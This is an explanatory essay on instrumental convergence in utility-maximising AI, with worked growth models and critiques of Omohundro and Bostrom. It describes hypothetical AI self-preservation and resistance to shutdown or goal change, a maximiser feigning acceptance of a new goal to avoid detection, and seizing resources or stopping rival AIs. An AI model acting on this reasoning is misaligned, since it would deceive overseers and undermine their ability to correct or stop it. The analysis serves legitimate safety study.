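# Instrumental convergence and resource acquisition in utility-maximising AI designs

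## Final goals, utility functions and the claim that different goals need the same means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For example, a person who wants to restore old boats and a person who wants to run a choir will both look for money, free time and a large room. The thesis matters for artificial intelligence because, if it is right, people can expect a highly capable machine to seek energy, computing power and its own continued operation even if they don't know its final goals. Some of what it would seek will already be in human use.

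The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of instrumental convergence in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and its most quoted statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The reasoning is easiest to follow for machines that maximise a utility function.

### Utility and expected utility

The goal system of an AI design is the part that settles which outcomes count as better and how the machine chooses actions in their light. In many theoretical designs its core is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Actions seldom lead to one certain outcome, so the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

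EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose that an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it has made by the end of the day. It can run the one machine it owns, which is certain to make 100 clips, or spend the morning installing another. The installation works with probability 0.7, giving 200 clips by the end of the day, and fails with probability 0.3, giving 20. Installing the new machine therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 20 = 146, compared with 100 for running the old one, so the maximiser installs it. The new machine is only an instrumental goal, because the utility function counts clips and has no term for machines. The maximiser would not have this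 goal if the probability of success were 0.4, because the expected utility of installing the machine would then be only 92.

None of this requires an agent that knows everything or calculates perfectly. In *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky counts an agent with limited powers of calculation as a maximiser if, whenever it has worked out the consequences of two actions, it chooses the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

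### Unbounded and unconstrained utility functions

Writers on dangerous maximisers often confuse two properties of a utility function. An unbounded function has no highest value, so a better outcome is always conceivable. An unconstrained function assigns no penalty to harmful means or side effects. The paperclip maximiser that Yudkowsky describes has a utility function with no built-in ceiling. Its utility is proportional to the number of clips multiplied by the seconds each clip lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The function is also unconstrained, because nothing else affects its value.

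The properties come apart easily, though. Take a function that awards one point for each paperclip and deducts a million for each person hurt in the making. It is still unbounded, but it is no longer unconstrained, because harm now costs the agent something. (Whether it costs enough is a further question, since a large enough pile of clips would outweigh any fixed penalty.)

A bounded utility function does not by itself limit the resources an agent will acquire. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if 32 clips exist that meet the specification, and 0 otherwise. The agent can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. If it puts the probability that all the clips are in order at 0.99, a round of inspection and repair that raises this to 0.999 adds 0.009 to its expected utility. Another round might add 0.0009. The gains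 shrink quickly but never reach zero, so the agent will keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for testing, as long as the work doesn't use up anything it values and no other action would raise expected utility more.

The proviso matters a great deal, because if each round carries a fixed penalty, however small, the benefit of another round will eventually be less than the penalty. The 32-clip agent is a problem because of what its utility function leaves out, and a designer who worried only about open-ended goals would have judged it safe.

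### Bostrom's thesis and its two parts

Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. Still, if it is true, we can't assume that a machine cares about people just because it is intelligent.

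Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a very intelligent machine would do, even though its possible goals vary so widely. If the designers are competent, one can ask what goal they meant to give the machine. If the machine is a close copy of a human brain, one can expect it to keep some human motives, though copying and later enhancement could corrupt them. If neither condition holds, one can ask what means would be useful to an agent whatever its final goal. Only this third method needs no detailed knowledge of the final goal. Bostrom expects it to become more useful as machines become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which means would really serve its goal.

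The instrumental convergence thesis turns this last method into a general claim. Bostrom calls certain instrumental values convergent, meaning that an agent that attained them would be more likely to achieve its goal, and that this is true for "a wide range of final goals" and in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values, and discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

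Bostrom writes "a wide range" rather than "all", which is more cautious than many later retellings, and spends much of the paper on exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge. Gathering more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks efficient technology for it, and may be impossible for one whose rivals have already taken everything. The thesis also does not let anyone predict particular actions, since a very intelligent agent may find ways to get resources that no human has thought of.

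Bostrom also avoids Omohundro's term "drives" for these goals. The word suggests an urge that willpower might resist, but a convergent instrumental goal need not involve any feeling. For example, most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, whatever their other goals, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file one.

Bostrom's sentence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the two halves separate names:

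- Goal Realization: there are several values whose attainment would make an agent's final goal more likely to come about, for many goals and in many situations.
- Goal Pursuit: there are several values that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.

Goal Realization can be true where Goal Pursuit is false. An ordinary chess program would win more games on a faster computer, but it does nothing to obtain one because it can only choose among legal moves. Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization only if the agent can pursue the means, recognises that they are useful, and chooses its actions based on its final goal.

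An unconstrained maximiser with wide enough powers of action fits that description best, which is why it dominates the literature. Even such a maximiser may not pursue a means that raises its chance of success, because another action may have higher expected utility, as was the case with the new paperclip machine once its installation became unreliable. It is also unclear how many AI systems resemble maximisers. Thorstad observes that arguments for Goal Pursuit commonly assume agents that have goals and optimise them, and he also argues that the leading defences of the thesis are too weak to support predictions of catastrophe.

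### The Riemann machine and the paperclip maximiser

The thesis is best known through two thought experiments. In one, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that a machine given the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859, might take over the whole Earth to build better supercomputers. The example illustrates instrumental convergence clearly because a proof itself requires no raw material. The machine would take metal and electricity only to run the search.

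Bostrom uses a similar case, an agent that values only calculating the decimals of pi. Such an agent might work peacefully alongside people for as long as that produced the most decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from a world without humans, the same goal would give it a reason to get rid of them. Its earlier good behaviour would also have been instrumental, so it would be poor evidence of how the agent would act in changed circumstances.

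The paperclip maximiser appeared twice in 2003. In March, Yudkowsky referred in passing to a machine intelligence devoted to making endless paperclips, on a futurist mailing list called Extropians. That summer, Bostrom (2003) described a scenario in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in which well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing a goal system. The result is a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into factories. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom adds that a machine with such a goal would resist any attempt to change it.

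Yudkowsky has since said that he had a different mistake in mind, in which the designers lose control of what the machine comes to value. Nobody asks for paperclips, but the machine's arbitrary final goal happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes that look like them. The two versions differ in how the machine gets a bad goal, but what follows is the same in both.

A machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis and one built to make paperclips would both have uses for energy, computers and freedom from interference, although their final goals have nothing in common. Paperclips are a slightly less clear example of this convergence, since a machine that makes things out of metal would need metal anyway.

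Bostrom presented the story as a possibility, not a forecast. The 2003 paper says it "could result" from a design error and calls its own contents a "cartoonish sketch". In an interview for Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Bostrom called the paperclip case a "stand-in for a wider category of possible failures" and said that almost any other goal would serve as well. The claim is that if a sufficiently capable machine truly maximised a goal that its designers had not specified with great care, the things people value would disappear as a side effect. Someone can accept this conditional claim and still doubt that anyone will build such a machine.

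Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in Minsky's example, without commandeering anyone's computers. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, told to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis", had failed but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a certain function, and Claude raised the share of them proven to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof after months of work with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

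This episode rules out one reading of Minsky's story, that any machine clever enough to solve the problem would seize the planet first. The problem did not require a planet's worth of computing, and a system could do much of the work without a goal system in which everything else counts as raw material. In Thorstad's terms, the episode is evidence against a sweeping version of Goal Pursuit. It does not affect Goal Realization, because extra computing power would presumably still have been useful.

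This example shows very little about unconstrained maximisers, because there is no good reason to think that Claude is one. Claude is a language model, its training rewarded more than correct answers, and Alpöge worked with it throughout. A machine that valued only a correct proof would have been in the same position as the agent with 32 paperclips, for which finishing the job is no reason to stop.

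The human checkers stopped once they were confident in the proof, because they had other uses for their time and machines. An unconstrained maximiser of the probability that the proof was correct would have had no other uses for them, so it would have kept checking. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in them was the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians state it, and several proof checkers, some by outside contributors and in different programming languages, accepted the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities then announced their "full confidence" in the result. They could have run the checks a thousand times more, but that would have made them only very slightly surer.

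## Why a maximiser gathers resources

A machine that makes paperclips needs metal, and a machine that keeps checking a finished proof needs computers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any goal creates a need for resources, so AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", including drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

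Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so his claim is about defaults. A designer might counteract the resource drive by writing a penalty for theft into the utility function, for example, and if the machine then never stole anything, that would not refute the claim. The definition also makes the claim harder to test, because when a capable machine leaves other people's property alone, a supporter can usually find something that might have counteracted the drive.

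### Omohundro's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable system with a goal will come to act like a maximiser of expected utility.
2. Everything the system does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and for almost any goal, having more of these makes better outcomes possible.
3. Getting more resources therefore tends to raise the system's expected utility, so the system will try to get them.
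4. If the utility function gives no weight to other people's losses, the system has no reason to spare them except where harming them would get in its way.

Omohundro (2009) defends the claim about maximisers with an example in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short conference talk. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position by its own standards. The expected utility theorem, a result in economics that goes back to John von Neumann, generalises the example. On Omohundro's reading, other agents can exploit any agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility, and that agent will lose resources and get nothing in return. Competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they have found so far, but a machine that can rewrite its own program could look for all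 of its weaknesses. Omohundro expects it to remove them if the repairs do not take too many resources.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, reply that the theorem does not show that a machine would make these repairs. People are not maximisers. They fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they seldom lose money to the same trick repeatedly, and a machine that was equally hard to cheat would have little reason to become fully consistent. It might even judge the change dangerous, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in expected utility. A machine that did not fully understand its own values could therefore lose some of them permanently. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that a generic AI design almost certainly *could* develop Omohundro's drives, but that showing it very likely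 *would* requires further assumptions.

This is a good objection to the claim that capable machines will turn into maximisers, but it leaves the rest of the argument unanswered for a machine that already is one.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and its utility function assigns no penalty to either. It would rather get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. This gives it a reason to explore, eventually in space, where most resources are. If others already hold the resources, Omohundro expects such systems to take them "by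 trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

The same reasoning can also lead to benign behaviour. The robot has to discover and install a better search algorithm only once, and the algorithm then saves computing power for as long as the robot runs. Omohundro also expects such systems to find new ways of using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy.

The weak point in this part of the argument is the move from having resources to getting them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out exactly what is true about having more. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent now, and let Π₂ be a larger set that contains all of those plans and some new ones. If V(π) is the expected value of plan π, then, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it in symbols:

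sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

Here "sup" is the highest value that the plans in a set reach or approach. Adding plans to the set cannot lower this value, because the agent can ignore them.

This result shows only that new options leave the agent at least as well off, not necessarily better off. A robot gains nothing from a library it never opens. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, say that resources have positive value when the agent's best strategy includes an action that it can take only if it has them. The result also assumes that gaining new options uses up nothing and leaves the old ones as good as they were. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke other people to respond. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) compares idealisations like this one to a well-known theorem that free information never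 harms a maximiser, which is informative even though information is almost never free.

### A model of growth and production

A small model shows when acquiring resources is worthwhile. Suppose an agent has 100 machines and ten periods. In each period, the machines either make one paperclip each or build more machines, increasing their number by 40%. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips at the end. When the machines build more machines, the agent gives up only the paperclips they could have made in that period.

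If the agent is going to grow at all, it should do so first, because a machine built early can work in more of the later periods. The sensible plans therefore differ only in the number of periods of growth, *k*. After *k* periods the agent has 100 × 1.4^k machines and 10 − k periods left, so it makes

100 × 1.4^k × (10 − k)

clips in total.

| Periods of growth | Machines at the end of growth | Clips |
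|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 196 | 1,568 |
| 4 | 384 | 2,305 |
| 6 | 753 | 3,012 |
| 7 | 1,054 | 3,162 |
| 8 | 1,476 | 2,952 |
| 9 | 2,066 | 2,066 |
| 10 | 2,893 | 0 |

The best plan is to grow for seven periods and produce for three. The agent spends 70% of its time building machines.

In the table, the agent keeps growing while four or more periods remain. This is because, with *r* periods left, one more period of growth followed by production beats immediate production if 1.4 × (r − 1) > r, or r > 3.5. More generally, if the machines grow at a rate *g* per period, the agent grows while r > 1 + 1/g.

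Now suppose the agent values digits of pi instead of paperclips, and each machine can compute one digit per period. The calculation does not change, so the best plan is the same. Someone who watched only the first seven periods could not tell which goal the agent had. The plan is also the same for any utility function that always rises with total output, including a bounded one. For example, a function that climbs towards 1 without reaching it would still rank 3,162 clips above 3,012.

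*Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and says that even an agent that only calculates digits of pi has a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. The model only partly supports this, because the agent stops adding machines with three periods left, when more machines would mean fewer digits. But this is not very reassuring if the deadline is far away. Given 100 periods, the agent would add machines for 97 of them and have about 15 quadrillion before it calculated its first digit, provided that it didn't run out of materials.

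The agent's metal would run out, which gives it a reason to take other people's property. Suppose the agent owns only enough metal to bring its total to 300 machines. Its best plan is to grow for three periods and produce for seven, which gives 1,921 clips. With enough extra metal to lift the limit, it could make about 1,240 more clips, whether that metal was unclaimed in the ground or part of somebody's house.

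An agent with little time does not invest. If it has three periods, producing from the start gives 300 clips, while growing for one period and producing for two gives 280. Slow growth has the same effect. At a growth rate of 10%, an agent with ten periods makes 1,000 clips by producing from the start and 990 if it grows for one period first.

Armstrong and his co-authors offer people as possible counterexamples to Omohundro's argument, since many reject high-powered careers and some sacrifice mental ability for other pleasures. A reader replied in the comments that a maximiser would also give up an instrumental good for a final one, just as people who earn money also spend it on trips to Tahiti. The reader is right about the logic. The agent in the model makes the same switch in its eighth period, and someone with a short working life and a long training ahead of them is in a similar position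 to the agent with three periods. This does not show that people are maximisers, but it does make their failure to accumulate money and power weak evidence against Omohundro's argument.

### Why a capped goal can still use unlimited resources

Suppose next that the agent's utility is 1 if at least 500 clips exist at the end, and 0 otherwise. The original 100 machines can make 500 clips in five periods, so the agent doesn't need more machines to reach its target.

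The agent has no reason to avoid growth either. The plan that ends with 3,162 clips also has a utility of 1, so the agent is indifferent between the two plans, and its choice will depend on how its program breaks ties. A higher target would make growth necessary again. With a target of 1,200 clips, the agent's original machines would fall 200 short, so it would have to grow for at least one period.

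So far the agent has been certain of the results, unlike Bostrom's agent with the 32 paperclips. The growth model shows how much such doubt can change an agent's plan. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has miscounted or that some of its clips are defective. A machine can now spend a period inspecting clips instead of making them. Every 100 machine-periods of inspection (a machine-period is one machine working for one period) cut the remaining chance of failure by 90%.

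If the agent does not grow, it has 1,000 machine-periods to use. It spends 500 making clips and 500 inspecting them, which reduces the chance of failure to one in two million. If it grows for seven periods first, it has 3,162 machine-periods and can spend 2,662 of them on inspection, which reduces the chance of failure to about one in 10^28.

The agent with a target of 500 clips therefore does best by growing for seven periods, just like an agent built to make as many clips as possible. That plan yields the most machine-periods, and the 500-clip agent can use every spare one for inspection.

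As with the 32 clips, a small penalty would change the plan, because all this growth adds less than one two-millionth of a unit of utility. If the designers had deducted a millionth of a unit for each extra machine, the deduction for the 954 machines added over seven periods would be nearly a thousandth of a unit. Even the deduction for the 40 machines added in a single period would far exceed their benefit, so the agent would keep its original 100.

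It is tempting to conclude that capped goals are easy to make safe. That depends on whether the designers can list in advance what the penalty should apply to. An agent that pays for each machine it builds could still rent machines, or persuade people to inspect the clips for it, at no cost to its utility. (Another approach is to build an agent that settles for a good enough plan instead of looking for the best one.)

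The calculation also assumes that more inspection always helps. If every machine used the same faulty gauge, adding a thousand more would not make the agent any surer. A maximiser that suspected this would stop adding such machines, though it might then use the resources to build a better gauge.

### Discounting, rivals and the cost of acquisition

An agent discounts if it gives less weight to outcomes the later they come. Discounting is a common assumption in mathematical work on AI. Hibbard (2014), for example, uses equations with discounted future utility to describe unintended AI behaviour. In the growth model, a modest discount makes little difference. If the clips made in each period count for 10% less than those made in the period before, the best plan is to grow for six periods instead of seven. At a discount of 30%, the agent does not grow at all, because one period of growth multiplies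 output by 1.4 but the delay multiplies the value of that output by 0.7, which leaves it worth 0.98 times as much as without growth.

The risk of loss has the same effect as discounting. If the agent has a 10% chance after each period of losing all its machines, but keeps the clips it has already made, the figures are the same as for a 10% discount.

Rivals can make an agent accumulate less, because there is little point in building machines that someone else will probably seize. They can also make it accumulate more. The agent with only three periods, for example, would make 300 clips by producing at once and 280 by growing first. Suppose that, after the first period, a rival takes half the machines of anyone who has fewer than 120. If the agent produces at once, it makes 100 clips, loses 50 machines and makes 50 clips in each of the remaining two periods, 200 in all. If it grows first,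 it has 140 machines, loses none and still makes 280 clips, so growing first is now the better choice.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes this reasoning further by arguing that a superintelligence with open-ended preferences would have an urgent reason to stop people from building a second one. It might have to share the universe's resources with the second superintelligence, or might not survive it. Because people would determine when the second one was built, the first might have to act before it was ready. The argument assumes that no amount of resources could satisfy the machine's preferences and that the machine has a real chance of succeeding.

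*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents an economic model of a paperclip-making AI that starts with no special means of taking resources from others or protecting its own. The AI can invest in power, which lets it take everything held by less powerful agents. It has to take from weaker agents before it can challenge stronger ones. The AI ends up with everything if taking from the weakest agents costs nothing, the cost rises smoothly with the target's power, and a further condition on costs and benefits holds. It does this by investing enough in power to become the strongest agent, rather than putting all its resources into paperclips.

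This is a useful correction to the usual picture, in which the machine turns whatever it can reach into paperclips. It also suggests that such a process might fail if even the weakest owners can defend what they have, since the AI may never get enough to move on to stronger ones.

Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but is not confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict and has less reason to start one, because cooperation looks better by comparison.

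The last assumption to change is that growth uses up nothing except time. Suppose each new machine uses up metal that would otherwise have made one clip. The best plan is now to grow for six periods, and the agent ends up with 2,359 clips. If each new machine uses up the metal for seven clips, the agent doesn't grow at all.

A paperclip maximiser counts harm to people against a plan only if the harm would lead to fewer paperclips. People can give it that effect by guarding their property or shutting down a machine that steals, but this deters the machine only while they are able to do it.

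### The conditions for accumulation

In the growth model without rivals, a maximiser has a reason to go on accumulating resources only while all of these conditions hold:

- More resources would raise the expected utility of its best plan. They would not do so if it were already certain of reaching its target, or if no further work could change the probability of success.
- Enough time is left to use them. Without discounting or other costs, this means more than 1 + 1/g periods, which is 3.5 periods at a growth rate of 40% and 11 at a growth rate of 10%.
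- Growth outpaces discounting and the risk of loss. If *d* is the weight of the next period's output relative to this period's, (1 + g) × d must be greater than 1, and with a deadline it must exceed 1 by some margin.
- The gain is greater than whatever the agent's utility function counts as a cost of acquisition, including any penalty its designers have written in. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an extreme case, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

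Rivals change the second and third conditions. If weak agents lose what they have, an agent may gather resources even when it would otherwise have too little time for that to be worthwhile. But an agent with plenty of time may hold back if gathering resources makes it a target.

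## Generic tools: survival, self-improvement and keeping the same goal

Resources are of little use to an agent that has stopped working or no longer has the goal it gathered them for. Writers on instrumental convergence therefore also list several generic tools, which are capabilities that help with many different goals. The usual ones are continued operation, copies and helpers, better reasoning, better technology, open options and an unchanged final goal, though all of them have exceptions.

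### Survival, copies and helpers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the value of survival with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running even though nobody programmed it to care about its own existence. The chess robot likewise can't win games while it is off, so Omohundro expects it to resist anyone who tries to unplug it.

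An agent has this reason to survive only while its survival would help achieve its goal. Bostrom restricts the argument to goals that extend some way into the future. A robot that cared only about serving one cup of coffee would have little reason to preserve itself after serving it. A paperclip maximiser that had run out of all other metal, and had nothing left to guard or check, would do best to turn its own body into clips.

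An agent whose final goal is its own shutdown fails if it survives, but it could still be harmful. If its goal includes staying off, it has a reason to get rid of anyone who might switch it on again, which is a problem for some designs that accept shutdown.

Most of these examples give the agent a single goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent may have several, and that a means to one of them may not serve the whole set. Suppose the robot cares about both coffee and obeying its owner, who is reaching for the off switch. Staying on would help with the coffee but would be disobedient, so the robot's choice depends on how much weight each goal has. A supporter could reply that survival would still serve most sets of goals on balance, which may be true, but the coffee example doesn't show it.

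The paper also distinguishes a general tendency to self-preservation from the one that a prediction of catastrophe depends on, which is a tendency to self-preservation even when the only way to survive is to kill people. A robot might protect itself in thousands of ordinary situations, by avoiding stairs and recharging its battery, and still not do so when that would require killing people.

An agent can also protect its goal by making copies of itself. If each of three copies has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the dangers are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.1%. Omohundro expects systems to spread their copies far apart so that one disaster can't destroy them all. He also expects them to create other agents that promote the same utility function. The original would usually still try to survive, because it would be surer of its own commitment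 to the goal than of theirs.

Whether copies help depends on exactly how the designers worded the goal. A chess program benefits from copies of itself if its goal is for programs like it to win as many games as possible, but they are dangerous rivals if its goal is to be the world champion itself.

### Better reasoning, technology and open options

Better reasoning helps an agent choose better means to almost any goal. But if the agent rewrites its own program, a mistake could last as long as an improvement, particularly if the mistake altered the goal. Omohundro concludes that a system able to modify itself would study its own workings closely and write out its goals before changing anything.

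Omohundro also doubts that designers could stop a capable system from improving itself. If they blocked access to its code, it might build another program to do the computing. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it might add a new layer of software and edit that instead. The second case assumes that the aversion applies only to one narrow kind of change, because a system that disliked self-improvement by any route would have no reason to look for a workaround.

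Bostrom argues that the value of cognitive improvements depends much more on the agent's circumstances. A piece of information is worth the difference between the expected value of the agent's best decision with it and without it, so information that would never change a decision is worth nothing. Consistency can also be worth nothing, for example to an agent that has incoherent beliefs about probability but never bets.

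The sea squirt is Bostrom's example of an animal that stops needing intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Some final goals rule out better reasoning. An agent might want to remain ignorant of certain facts, and the LessWrong Wiki gives the example of an AI that aims to be as unintelligent as possible.

At the other extreme, an agent might have fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Bostrom expects such an agent to value cognitive improvement very highly, because being first might let it shape the whole future.

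Better technology lets an agent turn the same inputs into more of what it values. It is worth pursuing only if the benefits outweigh the resources and effort needed to develop it, learn to use it and fit it in with existing equipment. Whether it is beneficial also depends on the agent's goals. Mechanised looms made more cloth for less work, but the Luddites, handloom weavers who expected the looms to make their skills worthless, had good reason to oppose them. An agent whose final goal was to preserve hand weaving would also have good reason to oppose them.

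Bostrom also gives reasons why a superintelligence with no serious rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It might have no use for the technology, or discount the future so steeply that the later benefits would never justify the effort. It might also avoid the technology to protect its own stability. A world government, for instance, could decide against a useful technology that would make rebellion easier.

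Keeping options open is useful because an agent rarely knows in advance which action it will need. Hibbard gives a small example from a program he wrote in 1980 to play Othello, a board game in which players can run short of legal moves. The program scored positions on several features and learned how much weight to give each one. It improved greatly when Hibbard added a feature for the number of moves available to the program minus the number available to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

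The Othello example shows how a preference for having options, and for restricting other people's, can emerge from learning what leads to success. The program's only goal was to win at Othello, so the example can't show that options help with most goals. The preference would be a handicap for an agent whose final goal was to bind itself permanently to a vow, because the agent would need to remove the option of breaking it.

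### Why an agent would keep its final goal

For software, keeping the same goal may matter more than survival. A program that moves to a new computer and deletes the old copy can still pursue its goal. But if someone gives it a different goal, it stops working toward the original one, even though it is still running. Bostrom therefore calls the preservation of final goals "in a sense even more fundamental than survival".

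In the standard illustration, someone offers Mahatma Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want anyone to die, and he can predict that he would probably kill if he took it, so he refuses. He judges the future by the values he has now, so it makes no difference that he would be perfectly happy with his murderous desires after taking the pill.

The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximiser that could change its goal to baking cakes. It would foresee that the change would lead to more cakes and fewer clips, and it would reject the change because its present utility function counts only clips. It doesn't need to value having a stable character. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the strong claim that an agent entirely devoted to maximising a utility function, and intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter the function, will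 never choose that action.

An agent can sometimes serve its present goal by changing it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make a million clips if people leave it alone, but there is a 90% chance that they will dismantle it before it makes any. They offer to spare it if it accepts a new utility function that also gives weight to human welfare, in which case it will make 400,000 clips. Refusing has an expected value of 100,000 clips, so the agent should accept. If it could pretend to accept and avoid detection, that would be better still by its own standards. Omohundro similarly suggests that criminal systems might agree to "rehabilitation", which would add law-abiding terms to their utility functions, to avoid imprisonment.

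Bostrom and Omohundro describe several other exceptions:

- An agent may change its goal to win other agents' trust. If it comes to value keeping its promises for their own sake, and others can verify this, they will be more willing to make deals with it.
- It may adopt a costly desire for revenge as a deterrent. Omohundro credits this case to Shulman. The agent would lose by carrying out the revenge, but if potential attackers can see that it would do so, they may not attack.
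- It may delete part of a complicated utility function to save storage, if that part is very unlikely ever to affect a decision.
- Its final goal may be about its own goals. Someone may want to become a more compassionate person, for example. Omohundro's more artificial case is an agent whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero.

People's goals also change in ways that are harder to classify. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. This person may already want to become a loving parent, or may want the experience of parenthood and accept the change as part of it. Either way, they don't treat preserving their final goals as an overriding priority.

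### The timing problem

The Gandhi example is persuasive partly because murder is wrong. Gandhi may refuse the pill because he believes he has a moral duty not to become a murderer, but instrumental convergence is supposed to hold even for agents with no moral beliefs. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that without an additional reason like this, a rational agent is free to abandon its goal.

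The argument by Southan and his co-authors concerns instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. They call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent that is only means-rational makes a mistake if it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires. If it drops the goal, it doesn't make this mistake, because it no longer has the goal.

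In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will remain unfinished. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it. The paper concludes that she is never means-irrational.

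What Southan and his co-authors call the delay objection is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and decides not to press the button. They agree that an agent normally acts irrationally if it deprives itself of something it will need later, such as a paintbrush. But they make an exception for the goal itself, because by the time the failure occurs, the agent no longer has that goal.

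A critic in a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong argued that this exception confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it. People can fail to achieve their goals through bad luck without being irrational. According to the critic, Marian is irrational because she knows on the first day that she must keep her goal to get a blue wall, and chooses not to keep it.

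This seems right if having a goal means wanting a certain outcome to come about. The reasoning behind the paper's exception may also apply to survival. If Marian lets someone kill her on the first evening, she doesn't have the goal on the second day either, so her goal would have given her no reason to stay alive. If that is implausible, it is a reason to doubt the paper's argument about goals.

But some philosophers think that rationality forbids only the combination of having an end and not taking the necessary means. Someone can then comply either by taking the means or by giving up the end. On this view, a person who gives up on becoming a concert pianist because of the hours of practice has not made a mistake about means, and perhaps Marian has not either.

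Other critics on the forum asked which values the agent uses to judge the future. One of them contrasted two quantities that an agent might maximise:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]  and  E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ is how the agent values states now, Vₜ is how it will value them at time *t*, and E is the expected value. Suppose an agent can make 100 paperclips a day for two days. On the first evening, it can change its goal to cakes, and it could bake 300 of them on the second day.

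| Choice on the first evening | Value by its present goal | Value by the goal it has each day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 200 | 200 |
| Change to the cake goal | 100 | 400 |

An agent keeps its goal if it maximises future utility as measured by that current goal. If it instead maximises utility as measured by whatever goal it has later, it will change its goal, preferably to whichever is easiest to satisfy. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion, that an agent will resist changes to its goal if it evaluates the future using its current one.

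Southan answered that the paper assumes neither formula and makes no prediction about what any agent will do. He accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and denied only that instrumental rationality *requires* the agent to keep it. He also found it plausible that people will build AI systems that evaluate the future by their present values, and that such systems would protect their goals. He considered this a different argument from instrumental convergence, because it depends on how people build AI systems, whereas the thesis was meant to cover even minds unlike any we know.

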